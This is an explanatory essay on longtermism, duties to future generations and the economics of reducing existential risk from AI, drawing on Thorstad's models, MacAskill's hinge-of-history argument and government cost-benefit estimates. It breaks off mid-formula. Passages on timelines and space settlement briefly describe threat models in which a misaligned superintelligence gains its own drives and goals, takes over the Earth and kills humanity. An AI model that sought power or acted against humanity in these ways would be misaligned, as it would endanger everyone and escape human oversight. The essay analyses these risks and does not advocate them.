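Mogensen argues against the claim that we must make future people better off, with their number held fixed, but the same view has consequences for extinction. On this view, we could make large sacrifices so that future generations exist, but the value of their lives would not oblige us to. But we would have a duty to prevent an AI regime that filled the future with lives not worth living.

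Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, even though most of the damage will fall on people not yet born and every serious climate policy changes who those people will be. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks non-identity cancels all obligations to future people. It is less effective against Mogensen's view, on which policies that create miserable lives are still wrong. But it is harder on that view to object to a policy that leaves later generations with decent lives when different people could have had much better ones, and much climate damage might have this result.

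### Strong reasons that are not duties

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the stakes principle on more general grounds. In Unruh's view, the duty to help others is itself limited. People should help often enough, but they may choose whom to help and how, and they have no general duty to do the most good they can. On this view, a donor who supports a local hospice does nothing wrong, even if donating to AI safety would have done thousands of times more good.

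Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, thinks this allows too much. If your finger were on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning swimmer, it would be indecent to refuse to press it because your personal cause is music. If there were also a button that supported the arts, and you could press only one, some people may think you could choose the arts over the swimmer. Hardly anyone would think so if the first button instead prevented a genocide.

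Chappell also questions why so much should depend on the word "duty". Good people, Chappell argues, want to know what they have most reason to do, and do not stop at the minimum that morality demands. If the far future gives them by far the strongest reasons, those reasons can settle how they use their money and careers, whether or not they would be blameworthy for choosing otherwise. Unruh anticipates something like this reply and asks what difference the stakes make if sacrifices for present and future people both go beyond duty. Chappell answers that the stakes determine which sacrifice is the better choice.

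That may be enough for a donor who wants to do as much good as possible, but it does not show that people now alive have an urgent *duty* to prevent an AI catastrophe. If caution were merely the better choice, a developer that launched early would have chosen badly without wronging anyone, and others would have weaker grounds for demanding that it stop. Heikkinen also argues that, on views that forbid adding up small claims, the option with the most long-term value can be impermissible, so the great good it would do is not a reason one may act on.

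### Justice, rights, trusteeship and attachment

These arguments all concern beneficence, or doing good. Floris (2026) describes the duty behind most discussions of longtermism as *undirected*, meaning that no particular person could demand that we fulfill it. Other traditions ground duties to the future differently. On some of these grounds, it is wrong to end humanity, while on others it is wrong only to leave a ruined world to the people who will live in it.

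John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), treats duties to future generations as a matter of fairness. He imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing which generation they belong to. They would agree that each generation should save something for the next, including capital, knowledge and just institutions. Once just institutions are secure, the duty is mainly to preserve them, which demands far less than making the future as good as possible. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, observe that discussions in this tradition focus mainly on the near to medium term. Rawls's savings principle gives no direct reason to prevent extinction, because his choosers take it for granted that later generations will exist, and a generation that died out would have no successors to treat unjustly.

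Rights have a similar limit. The philosopher Annette Baier, in a passage quoted by the podcast The Minefield, denies that future people lack rights just because they do not exist yet, or because we do not know who or how many they will be. This seems right in many cases. Someone who buries poison that will leak in three hundred years wrongs the people who drink it, whoever they turn out to be. But if humanity goes extinct, there will be no later people to wrong. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) object to longtermism on this point in *AI and the falling sky*, arguing that people who never exist because AI has ended humanity are not wronged by never existing. A right to be created would avoid the objection, but couples who decide against having children would then violate that right.

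Trusteeship involves past generations as well as future ones. In 1790 Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Ord builds on this idea in *The Precipice*, suggesting that we might repay earlier generations for what they did for us by doing the same for later ones. According to Jecker and colleagues, African philosophy also tends to treat past, present and future generations as one community. They add that its ethic of *ubuntu* permits some partiality towards people alive now.

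On this approach, extinction can wrong people who have already lived. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard consider someone who makes a great sacrifice, beyond the call of duty, because they reasonably judge that it will enable others to achieve a greater good. If the others then fail to promote that good, they wrong the person who made the sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard defend this account against Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who questions whether it yields a duty to prevent human extinction. The account avoids the puzzle about people who never exist, but how far into the future it applies depends on what earlier people were trying to make possible. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom had a stake in the next century or so, but less clearly in the next million years.

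Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) contains the most direct prohibition of extinction. Jonas argues that because modern technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself, our first duty is to ensure that future human beings exist and live genuinely human lives. This duty is not owed to particular future individuals, so extinction would violate it even though nobody would be left to complain. Jonas also holds that we may never gamble with humanity's existence, even for a great improvement. This would rule out launching a superintelligence with any serious chance of causing extinction, however many lives it might save. Jonas derives the duty from the controversial metaphysical claim that nature contains purposes and that existence is better than non-existence. A reader who rejects this claim needs some other explanation of why humanity must continue.

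Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. He asks how you would react if you knew that you would live out your natural life but that everyone else on Earth would die thirty days after your death. He thinks most of us would be devastated, and that many activities, from cancer research to writing novels, would lose their point. We depend on the existence of future people more than we realise, and valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. This gives us strong reasons to prevent extinction without adding up the value of 10¹⁴ lives. But because these reasons come from our attachments, they may not amount to duties, and they do not grow in proportion to the number of people who might live. Someone who wants science and music to survive need not care ten times as much about ten million years of them as about one million.

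In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener draws nearly the opposite lesson from personal attachment, arguing that we have reason to care less about people in the far future than about our contemporaries because caring equally would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. Riedener still thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

These grounds support weak longtermism better than strong longtermism. Partnership, attachment and Jonas's imperative all give reasons to keep humanity going, but none implies that a future thousands of times larger would make the duty thousands of times weightier. Deontic strong longtermism depends on that proportionality to put the far future ahead of almost any good we could do today.

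### Whose duty it is

If you walk past a drowning child, you have a duty to help because you are there and can swim. You need no special connection to the child, and if a lifeguard is already in the water, the duty passes to the lifeguard. The present generation's duty to future generations could work the same way. People in 2100 cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2040, so the duty falls to people alive before then. But if later generations will be wiser and better equipped to deal with some other danger, we may leave it to them.

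Unruh, in *On our special relationship with future generations*, argues that we have special responsibilities towards future generations because we bring them into existence, unlike strangers in a faraway galaxy. Parents cannot hand over responsibility for their children just because the neighbours are richer. On this view, the present generation would have duties even if it were not the best placed to help. However, because these responsibilities come from creating people, they seem to apply to how we treat the generations we create, without requiring us to create them.

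Lloyd argues that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save, much as many philosophers think special relationships do. A contemporary dying of malaria would then have a stronger claim on us than someone who will die of it in a thousand years. The far future could still matter, but a large enough difference in the strength of these duties would undermine the view that it should usually come first.

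The duty may also fall more heavily on governments than on private citizens. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the usual case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. One reason is that government decisions have higher stakes. Greaves and MacAskill cite Thomas Nagel's observation that consequences matter more in public morality than in private morality, and suggest that the size of the stakes partly explains the difference. Governments also have fewer personal projects to protect. AI developers differ from both governments and private citizens because they would create the danger themselves, so they have duties not to impose risks on others as well as duties to help.

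### Demandingness and the neglect of the present

Philosophers have long worried that utilitarianism would require rich people to give most of what they own to the global poor. Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that they misdescribed the problem, because if utilitarianism is true, improving the long-term future seems to trump any obligation to help people who are badly off today. This changes how long morality's demands might last. A campaign against extreme poverty could succeed and end, and the share of people living in extreme poverty roughly halved between 1990 and 2010. The work of protecting humanity's next million years may never be finished in this way.

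Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, neither society nor most individuals in rich countries are anywhere near it. They do not offer a new solution to the problem of demandingness. Their argument supports doing more, but not the much larger sacrifices that the stakes principle might require if there were no limit. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that longtermism may call for less than 2% of world output, which would be a modest burden by comparison.

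Longtermist spending can take help away from people who need it, even if the total is small. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* argues bluntly that because money and talent are limited, whatever longtermists devote to distant centuries comes at the expense of people suffering now. Jecker and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument about AI. They worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, and that these fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. In a preliminary study they cite, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race, ethnicity or gender. They also point to people about whom AI developers have little data. In 2018, the average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90%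 of people had no internet access, generated none.

Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously alongside these other problems. Their deeper complaint is about who sets the priorities. They argue that longtermists claim to take the standpoint of all humanity, although their leading advocates come from a narrow group of Western philosophers and technology companies, and some of those companies profit from AI. That is a good reason to examine the advocates' estimates closely and to include other people in the decision, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong or that the people left out would want less protection from extinction.

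Jecker and colleagues cite no study that measures whether warnings about extinction divert attention, and some of their evidence suggests that they don't. In 2023, when extinction warnings were prominent in the news, *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists about AI in science. It found that 69% worried that AI tools would encourage reliance on patterns without understanding, and 58% worried that results could entrench bias. These respondents were still concerned about immediate problems, though the poll is little evidence of what politicians or donors were paying attention to.

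Some work also serves both causes. Better methods for testing AI systems might reveal a biased medical model as well as a dangerous one, and preventing a global catastrophe would protect the poor along with everyone else. But this overlap does not resolve the conflict when the two causes compete for the same money. Jecker and colleagues report MacAskill's concession that longtermism favours moving some resources away from the global poor. A donor who switches $10,000 from bednets to AI safety can expect about two or three more people to die of malaria. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the switch would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion, and it will almost certainly have saved nobody. A donor with a fixed budget cannot avoid this particular trade-off, though a society can by spending a little more on both causes.

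## Why the present is said to be the time to act

A longtermist with money to give need not give it this year. If humanity lasts for a million years, a delay of two centuries uses up a fiftieth of one per cent of that time, and the money can grow in the meantime. An argument for acting now needs four more claims:

- the risk of existential catastrophe is unusually high at present;
- people alive today can lower it;
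- the loss would be permanent, so nobody could make up for it later;
- the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming period.

If the last claim is false, people who survive this century will face the same danger in every later century, and humanity probably won't last long whatever anyone does now. Philosophers call the view that risk is high now but will be very low later the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

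### The case for waiting

In a podcast episode on "patient philanthropy", Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) talk with the economist Philip Trammell about the case for saving money to give later. An investment of $1,000 at 5% a year grows to about $17 million in two centuries. Later donors will also know more. Two hundred years ago nobody understood germs, so nobody could have known that bednets were worth buying.

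Most people care little about what happens after they die, which makes the distant future cheap to buy. In Trammell's example, a hundred-year lease on land sells for about 90% of the price of owning it outright, so someone who buys a plot and leases it out for a century gets the use of it after that for about a tenth of the price. Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) models two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything early on and the patient one pays for everything later.

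A fund that waits for centuries might lose its money in a war, or its trustees might drift from its purpose. Trammell treats these dangers as reductions in the rate of return. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a post from December 2025, objects that poor recipients could invest the money themselves. At 7% a year, $10 billion in shares would grow to $8.68 trillion by 2126. This is correct if the recipients save all of it, but Trammell expects them to spend most of it.

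A near deadline can make spending now better than investing to spend later. At 7% a year, money doubles in about ten years. If there is a probability p that the opportunity will have gone by then, waiting does 2(1 − p) times as much good as spending now, other things being equal. Spending now is therefore better only if p is above 50%, unless money does more good today than it will later. Trammell accepts that people who expect AI to transform society within the next decade or so have an important and fleeting opportunity, and should spend. But a pivotal period lasting a few centuries would not be reason enough to spend now, because a donor could invest for 350 years and spend a far larger sum while it still mattered.

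Danger alone is a weak reason to hurry. Suppose rays from space had a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, and nobody could do anything about them. A patient donor would treat this roughly as a loss of one percentage point from the yearly return on investments. High risk makes a large difference to timing when people can do something useful about it.

By 2026 the dispute over timing was about years instead of centuries. According to Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill now advises large donors to invest until an intelligence explosion, a period when AI improves extremely fast, and suggests giving away about 5% of their present budget before the end of 2029. Carol N favours 30–50%, partly because other donors' fortunes are also growing, which will make later dollars less scarce. She also urges donors to spend "while humans still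 have some power in the world". MacAskill grants that the best use of money now is often whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Both are planning for a pivotal period that may be close.

### The hinge of history

Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive, and that if we survived them, our descendants could spread through the galaxy. Ord agrees, and emphasises that the risks people create have exceeded natural ones since the invention of nuclear weapons. MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit hardly argued for the claim, and finds it improbable.

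MacAskill calls a time influential if spending a given amount directly, rather than investing it, does a lot of expected good. The hinge claim is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. MacAskill argues that, before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 10¹⁸, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million.

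A claim can be believable even if it starts with a low probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet you believe it when you see it. But if the cards are in perfect sequence, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks we should be similarly suspicious when we seem to be living at the most important time in history, because faulty reasoning would explain that impression better than its being true would. We notice events in our own time more easily than those in other times, and people who want more action on extinction have a motive to overrate the danger.

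To raise the probability from one in 100 million to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. That ratio may be only about three for a statistically significant result from a well-run medical trial. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be millions of times stronger than that.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definition misses Parfit's point that humanity's survival is in doubt. On that definition, the hinge of history claim is true only if a vast number of people will actually live. Anyone who knew it was true would therefore know that humanity survives, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction.

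The starting probability is much higher if the size of the future is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, a random person's chance of being among the million most influential is one in 7,700. Multiplying by 10% gives one in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in 10¹⁸. The evidence would then have to be about 8,600 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The starting probability no longer makes the claim almost impossible to support, though the evidence needed is still strong and the 10% is part of the dispute.

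Ord proposes a starting probability that gives people who live early a higher chance of being the most influential. Wiblin suggests that on such a view this century might start with a 1% chance of being the most pivotal, rising to perhaps 10% once we look at what is happening. MacAskill objects that by the same method we would have predicted that the most influential people very probably lived in the past.

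MacAskill also argues from history. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most existential risks and held moral views that we now find appalling. We would prefer that person to have passed money on to us instead of spending it. If knowledge keeps growing, our successors will be better placed than we are to use resources well, so we should pass resources on to them. Mogensen answers that a rise in the good that spending achieves doesn't show whether we should save, because the good that saving achieves may have risen just as fast. It is also unclear what counts as saving. MacAskill includes time spent recruiting altruists, but seems to treat other efforts to change people's values as spending.

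MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, so a single group can influence all of it. Economic growth is also too fast to last. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth means that people are working through the possible inventions quickly, which makes them more likely to find a decisive one. MacAskill thinks this is good evidence that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but poor evidence that they are alive today.

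These arguments are about donors, who can invest their money and give it later. For a developer with a superintelligence ready to launch, being patient means holding back. MacAskill's argument from history supports doing so if later people will understand the system better. Someone can therefore doubt that we live at the hinge of history and still object to an irreversible launch.

### Thorstad's model

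The philosopher David Thorstad grants longtermists most of their moral assumptions and asks whether a high risk of extinction really makes preventing it more valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model due to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

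v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20% this comes to 4v, and with r at 1% it comes to 99v.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

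(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

If existential risk is higher, efforts to reduce it prevent a likelier disaster but protect a future that is shorter by the same factor, so the level of risk does not change the value of those efforts.

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4v | 99v |
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 100v |
| Rise in the chance of survival if this century's risk is halved | 10 points | 0.5 points |
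| Value of halving this century's risk | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| Value of cutting this century's risk by one point | 0.05v | 1v |

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v. If we measure the reduction in percentage points, pessimism lowers its value, because each point is worth one-twentieth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 1%.

If later centuries are more valuable, reducing risk now can be worth far more, but mainly if risk is low. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Making every century safer does not help much either. If risk is 20% per century, reducing it by a tenth in all centuries is worth five-ninths of v, and reducing it by nine-tenths is worth 45v.

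The model greatly reduces Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate for AI safety, which was 100 lives saved per $100. If ten billion people live in each century and total risk stays at 20%, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. With the same guesses about what the money achieves, $100 then saves 0.05 lives. That is twice as good as bednets, down from 4,000 times as good in the original estimate.

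But v is very large. Greaves and MacAskill assumed only a 0.1% risk from AI. If that risk is instead 10%, within the same 20% total, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, as they guessed, the estimate becomes 5 lives per $100. This is 200 times as good as bednets, even if risk never falls in later centuries. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable at present, and denies only that pessimism makes it astronomically valuable. The model is therefore a better objection to prioritizing the far future over everything else than to spending money on AI safety.

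Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that published estimates confuse the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over all centuries, leave out the background risk from other dangers, and neglect how population changes over time.

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives illustrates the confusion about cumulative risk. The figure comes from multiplying 10¹⁶ lives, spread over ten million centuries, by a one-in-100-million improvement in the chance of having them. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average no more than about 1 in 540,000 per century. Making the present century slightly safer would not come close to lowering the average that far. Many estimates also assume that the Earth's population will stay near the maximum it can support, whereas demographers' best models project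 a decline.

These disagreements are about facts and modelling, not about whether future people matter. A longtermist who expects risk to fall steeply can accept Thorstad's algebra but reject the assumption that the risk, r, stays constant.

### Whether the danger will pass

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, and that risk then drops to a much lower level for good. Write S for the value of the future once humanity is safe. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

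f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first term, which covers the dangerous period, is always less than v. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be very large. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting a 20% risk by one-tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
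| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The case for acting now requires the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. The second has no real hope of surviving the year and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

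However, the argument can survive considerable doubt about a time of perils. Suppose you give only a 10% probability to the most favourable case in the table, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. That case alone contributes 16v to the expected value of the cut, against 0.1v if risk never falls. A critic who disputes the probabilities would have to think the favourable case very improbable to avoid the conclusion. But as that probability shrinks, the longtermist's argument depends more and more on small chances of enormous gains.

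Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the danger to pass. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, which Thorstad thinks lacks detail. If all countries began to act as one, for instance, a country with 5% of the world's people would care about twenty times as many people as before, so it might take existential risk twenty times as seriously. This would be a big improvement, but Thorstad thinks the argument needs one that is orders of magnitude bigger.

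The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise mechanism. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this eventually drives risk towards zero if society allocates its resources optimally. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but points out that the model makes risk depend on how much people consume, whereas dangers such as engineered pathogens and misaligned AI come mostly from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay for safety.

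Settling space would protect people against natural disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. Yet Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000, and total existential risk at one in six. Colonists on Mars would have little protection from a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they probably won't exist for many millennia.

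Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself would end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a superintelligence could put civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage existential risks. If aligned, such a system might detect a new pathogen early, stop wars between states and keep other developers from building something worse. It is also the only one of these routes that could plausibly end the period within a few decades, as the model requires.

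An aligned superintelligence would have to be very powerful to cut existential risk to 0.1% a century. If many rival groups had aligned superintelligences, each could invent weapons as well as defences, and there is no obvious reason why the risk would fall that far. A single system in charge of everything could keep the risk low, but mistakes in its values might last as long as it did. Aligning it with its owner is therefore not enough, since the owner might be a dictator.

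It would be a mistake to read this as a simple argument for caution.

If only a superintelligence can end the dangerous period, each year of delay is another year of exposure to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. The hypothesis does support the claim that a great deal depends on how the transition goes.

### How near the AI danger is

Most published figures for existential risk are considered guesses. Ord puts the risk at one in six by 2100, with nearly two-thirds of it coming from misaligned AI. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave 50%, but for the collapse of civilisation, which people might survive and recover from. If the risk is spread over most of a century, a donor has time to save money and give it later, so the case for urgency depends on evidence that the danger will come much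 sooner.

Some of that evidence concerns the speed of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For tasks that mostly involve software, this length was about an hour in March 2025, and METR has found that it doubles within months. These results are good evidence that AI systems will soon do long projects by themselves. They do not measure whether a system would try to take power or succeed in doing so.

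Some of the people building AI systems worry that these systems could soon cause human extinction. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks reports that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Their remarks followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence.

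These employees have seen systems that outsiders have not, and their warnings could hurt their employers. But they work closely together, so their opinions are not independent. People who join such a company are also likely to think from the start that its technology will be momentous. MacAskill's warning about overrating one's own time applies especially to them. An essay in Prospect describes a bias in the other direction. The philosopher Günther Anders, writing after Hiroshima, argued that people can build things whose consequences they cannot imagine. We may accept that everyone could die and still not feel it as a real possibility.

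Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the danger the employees describe is much narrower than they suppose. He worries about agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. Ordinary coding agents are different, and OpenAI found no high-severity incidents when it scanned tens of millions of records of their activity. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, because their abilities are too uneven. METR's results weaken this argument, at least for software, but do not refute it. Newport still wants companies to stop developing the dangerous kind of agent now, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue. So a sceptic about extinction can agree that some action is urgent.

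Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also criticised the quality of the arguments. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, without showing that this was possible or why it would matter. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies and institutions actually use AI. Their criticism seems fair, but they searched for papers in September 2024 and excluded everything that had not passed peer review, including most of what AI companies and independent evaluators publish. The weaknesses they found are a reason to distrust those papers' conclusions, but only slight evidence that the danger is distant.

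Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain than Hubinger. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on the book's website, they argue that advanced AI will have drives of its own, that its goals will probably be ones nobody intended, and that it will have both a motive and the means to kill us. They conclude that governments should stop the race to build it. They answer the charge that such warnings are hype by saying that a company's motives for talking about danger don't affect whether the danger is real, and that they were giving the same warning before these companies existed.

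The near-certainty in their title is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, so it does not by itself tell us how soon disaster will come. It also requires every step of the argument to hold. Someone who gave each of three steps an 80% chance, given the ones before, would give the conclusion about a 51% chance. That is far from certain, but it would still be an extraordinary risk to take.

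The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, firms still have to build products from it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Rapid progress on METR's tasks is compatible with this view, since a model can become much more capable long before a hospital or an army trusts it with important decisions.

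Slow adoption gives much less protection if the danger starts inside an AI company, because a developer can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how AI gains power, there should be visible failures and many chances to correct them. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the last chance to act comes before anyone builds the dangerous system, and it may pass without any warning the public would recognise.

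## Whether an imminent risk needs the argument from future generations

If an AI catastrophe comes within the next decade, most of the people it kills are alive today. Wanting to prevent that requires no view about population ethics or the next million years. Several writers who take existential risk seriously have therefore suggested leaving future generations out of the argument.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, complained that discussions of AI risk often began by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He thought it would be more persuasive to tell people under about fifty that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know. Häggström has come to a similar view. He still thinks there are good reasons for longtermism, but people dispute whether future lives belong in a count of expected deaths,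 and he now considers the longtermist argument "an impractical detour" when the danger could arrive by 2030.

Alexander also argues that the two ways of thinking rarely lead to different choices. To find a conflict, Alexander had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war.

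The conflict is more common for donors, though. Alexander calculates that a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction is worth as much as saving about 7,000 living people, which good global health charities could do for $30 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guesses, AI safety work does only about a third as much good for the same money. But if the risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, and the money removes the same share of it, the safety work does about thirty times as much good as the charities. A donor who ignores future generations therefore needs a high estimate of the risk, or of how much the money can reduce it, to choose AI safety over global health.

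Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would remove a hundredth of that risk. Counting only the years that living people would lose, the programme would cost an average of $9,200 per year of life saved. That is good value compared with health spending in rich countries, but poor value compared with the best global health programmes. Returns may also fall quickly. One contributor to the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) suggested that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion and the next more than $100 billion.

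The argument from the interests of people alive today is strongest when the danger is near. Lewis points out that someone who counts only these people should value the same cut in risk less if it comes ten years later, because some of them will have died by then. A catastrophe a century away would kill hardly anyone now alive.

### What governments already pay to save a life

Governments of rich countries set a much lower bar for cost-effectiveness than donors do, because they already spend millions of dollars to save one life. Their economists use the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not on a price for any particular person's death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would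 die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs and how much people spend on safety products such as smoke alarms.

The United States has about 340 million people. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000, to each of them. For the whole country that comes to

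340 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion

This sum leaves out foreigners as well as future generations. It is the most that would be worth paying for the cut, before any discount for delay. Whether anyone knows how to achieve the cut is a separate question.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a real list of policies. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their estimates, taken mainly from Ord, put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. Since at least five-ninths of the world's population would die, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which is about ten times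 the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their policies include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation uses deliberately cautious figures:

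1. A cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion for them alone.

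So the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the next generation is given no weight. Its benefits are over twenty times its cost, assuming the Department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in risk.

The size of the cut in risk is the weakest number. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems believable. They consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points the better estimate, but that would remove more than a quarter of the risk, which is a lot to expect from policies whose effects experts dispute.

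Some parts of the package are worth funding on much weaker assumptions. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total. On the cautious figures above, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

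### Jones's spending model

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up to make AI safer. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and at the end of a fixed period there is a single chance that everyone dies. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it would buy. Jones writes this condition as

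s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

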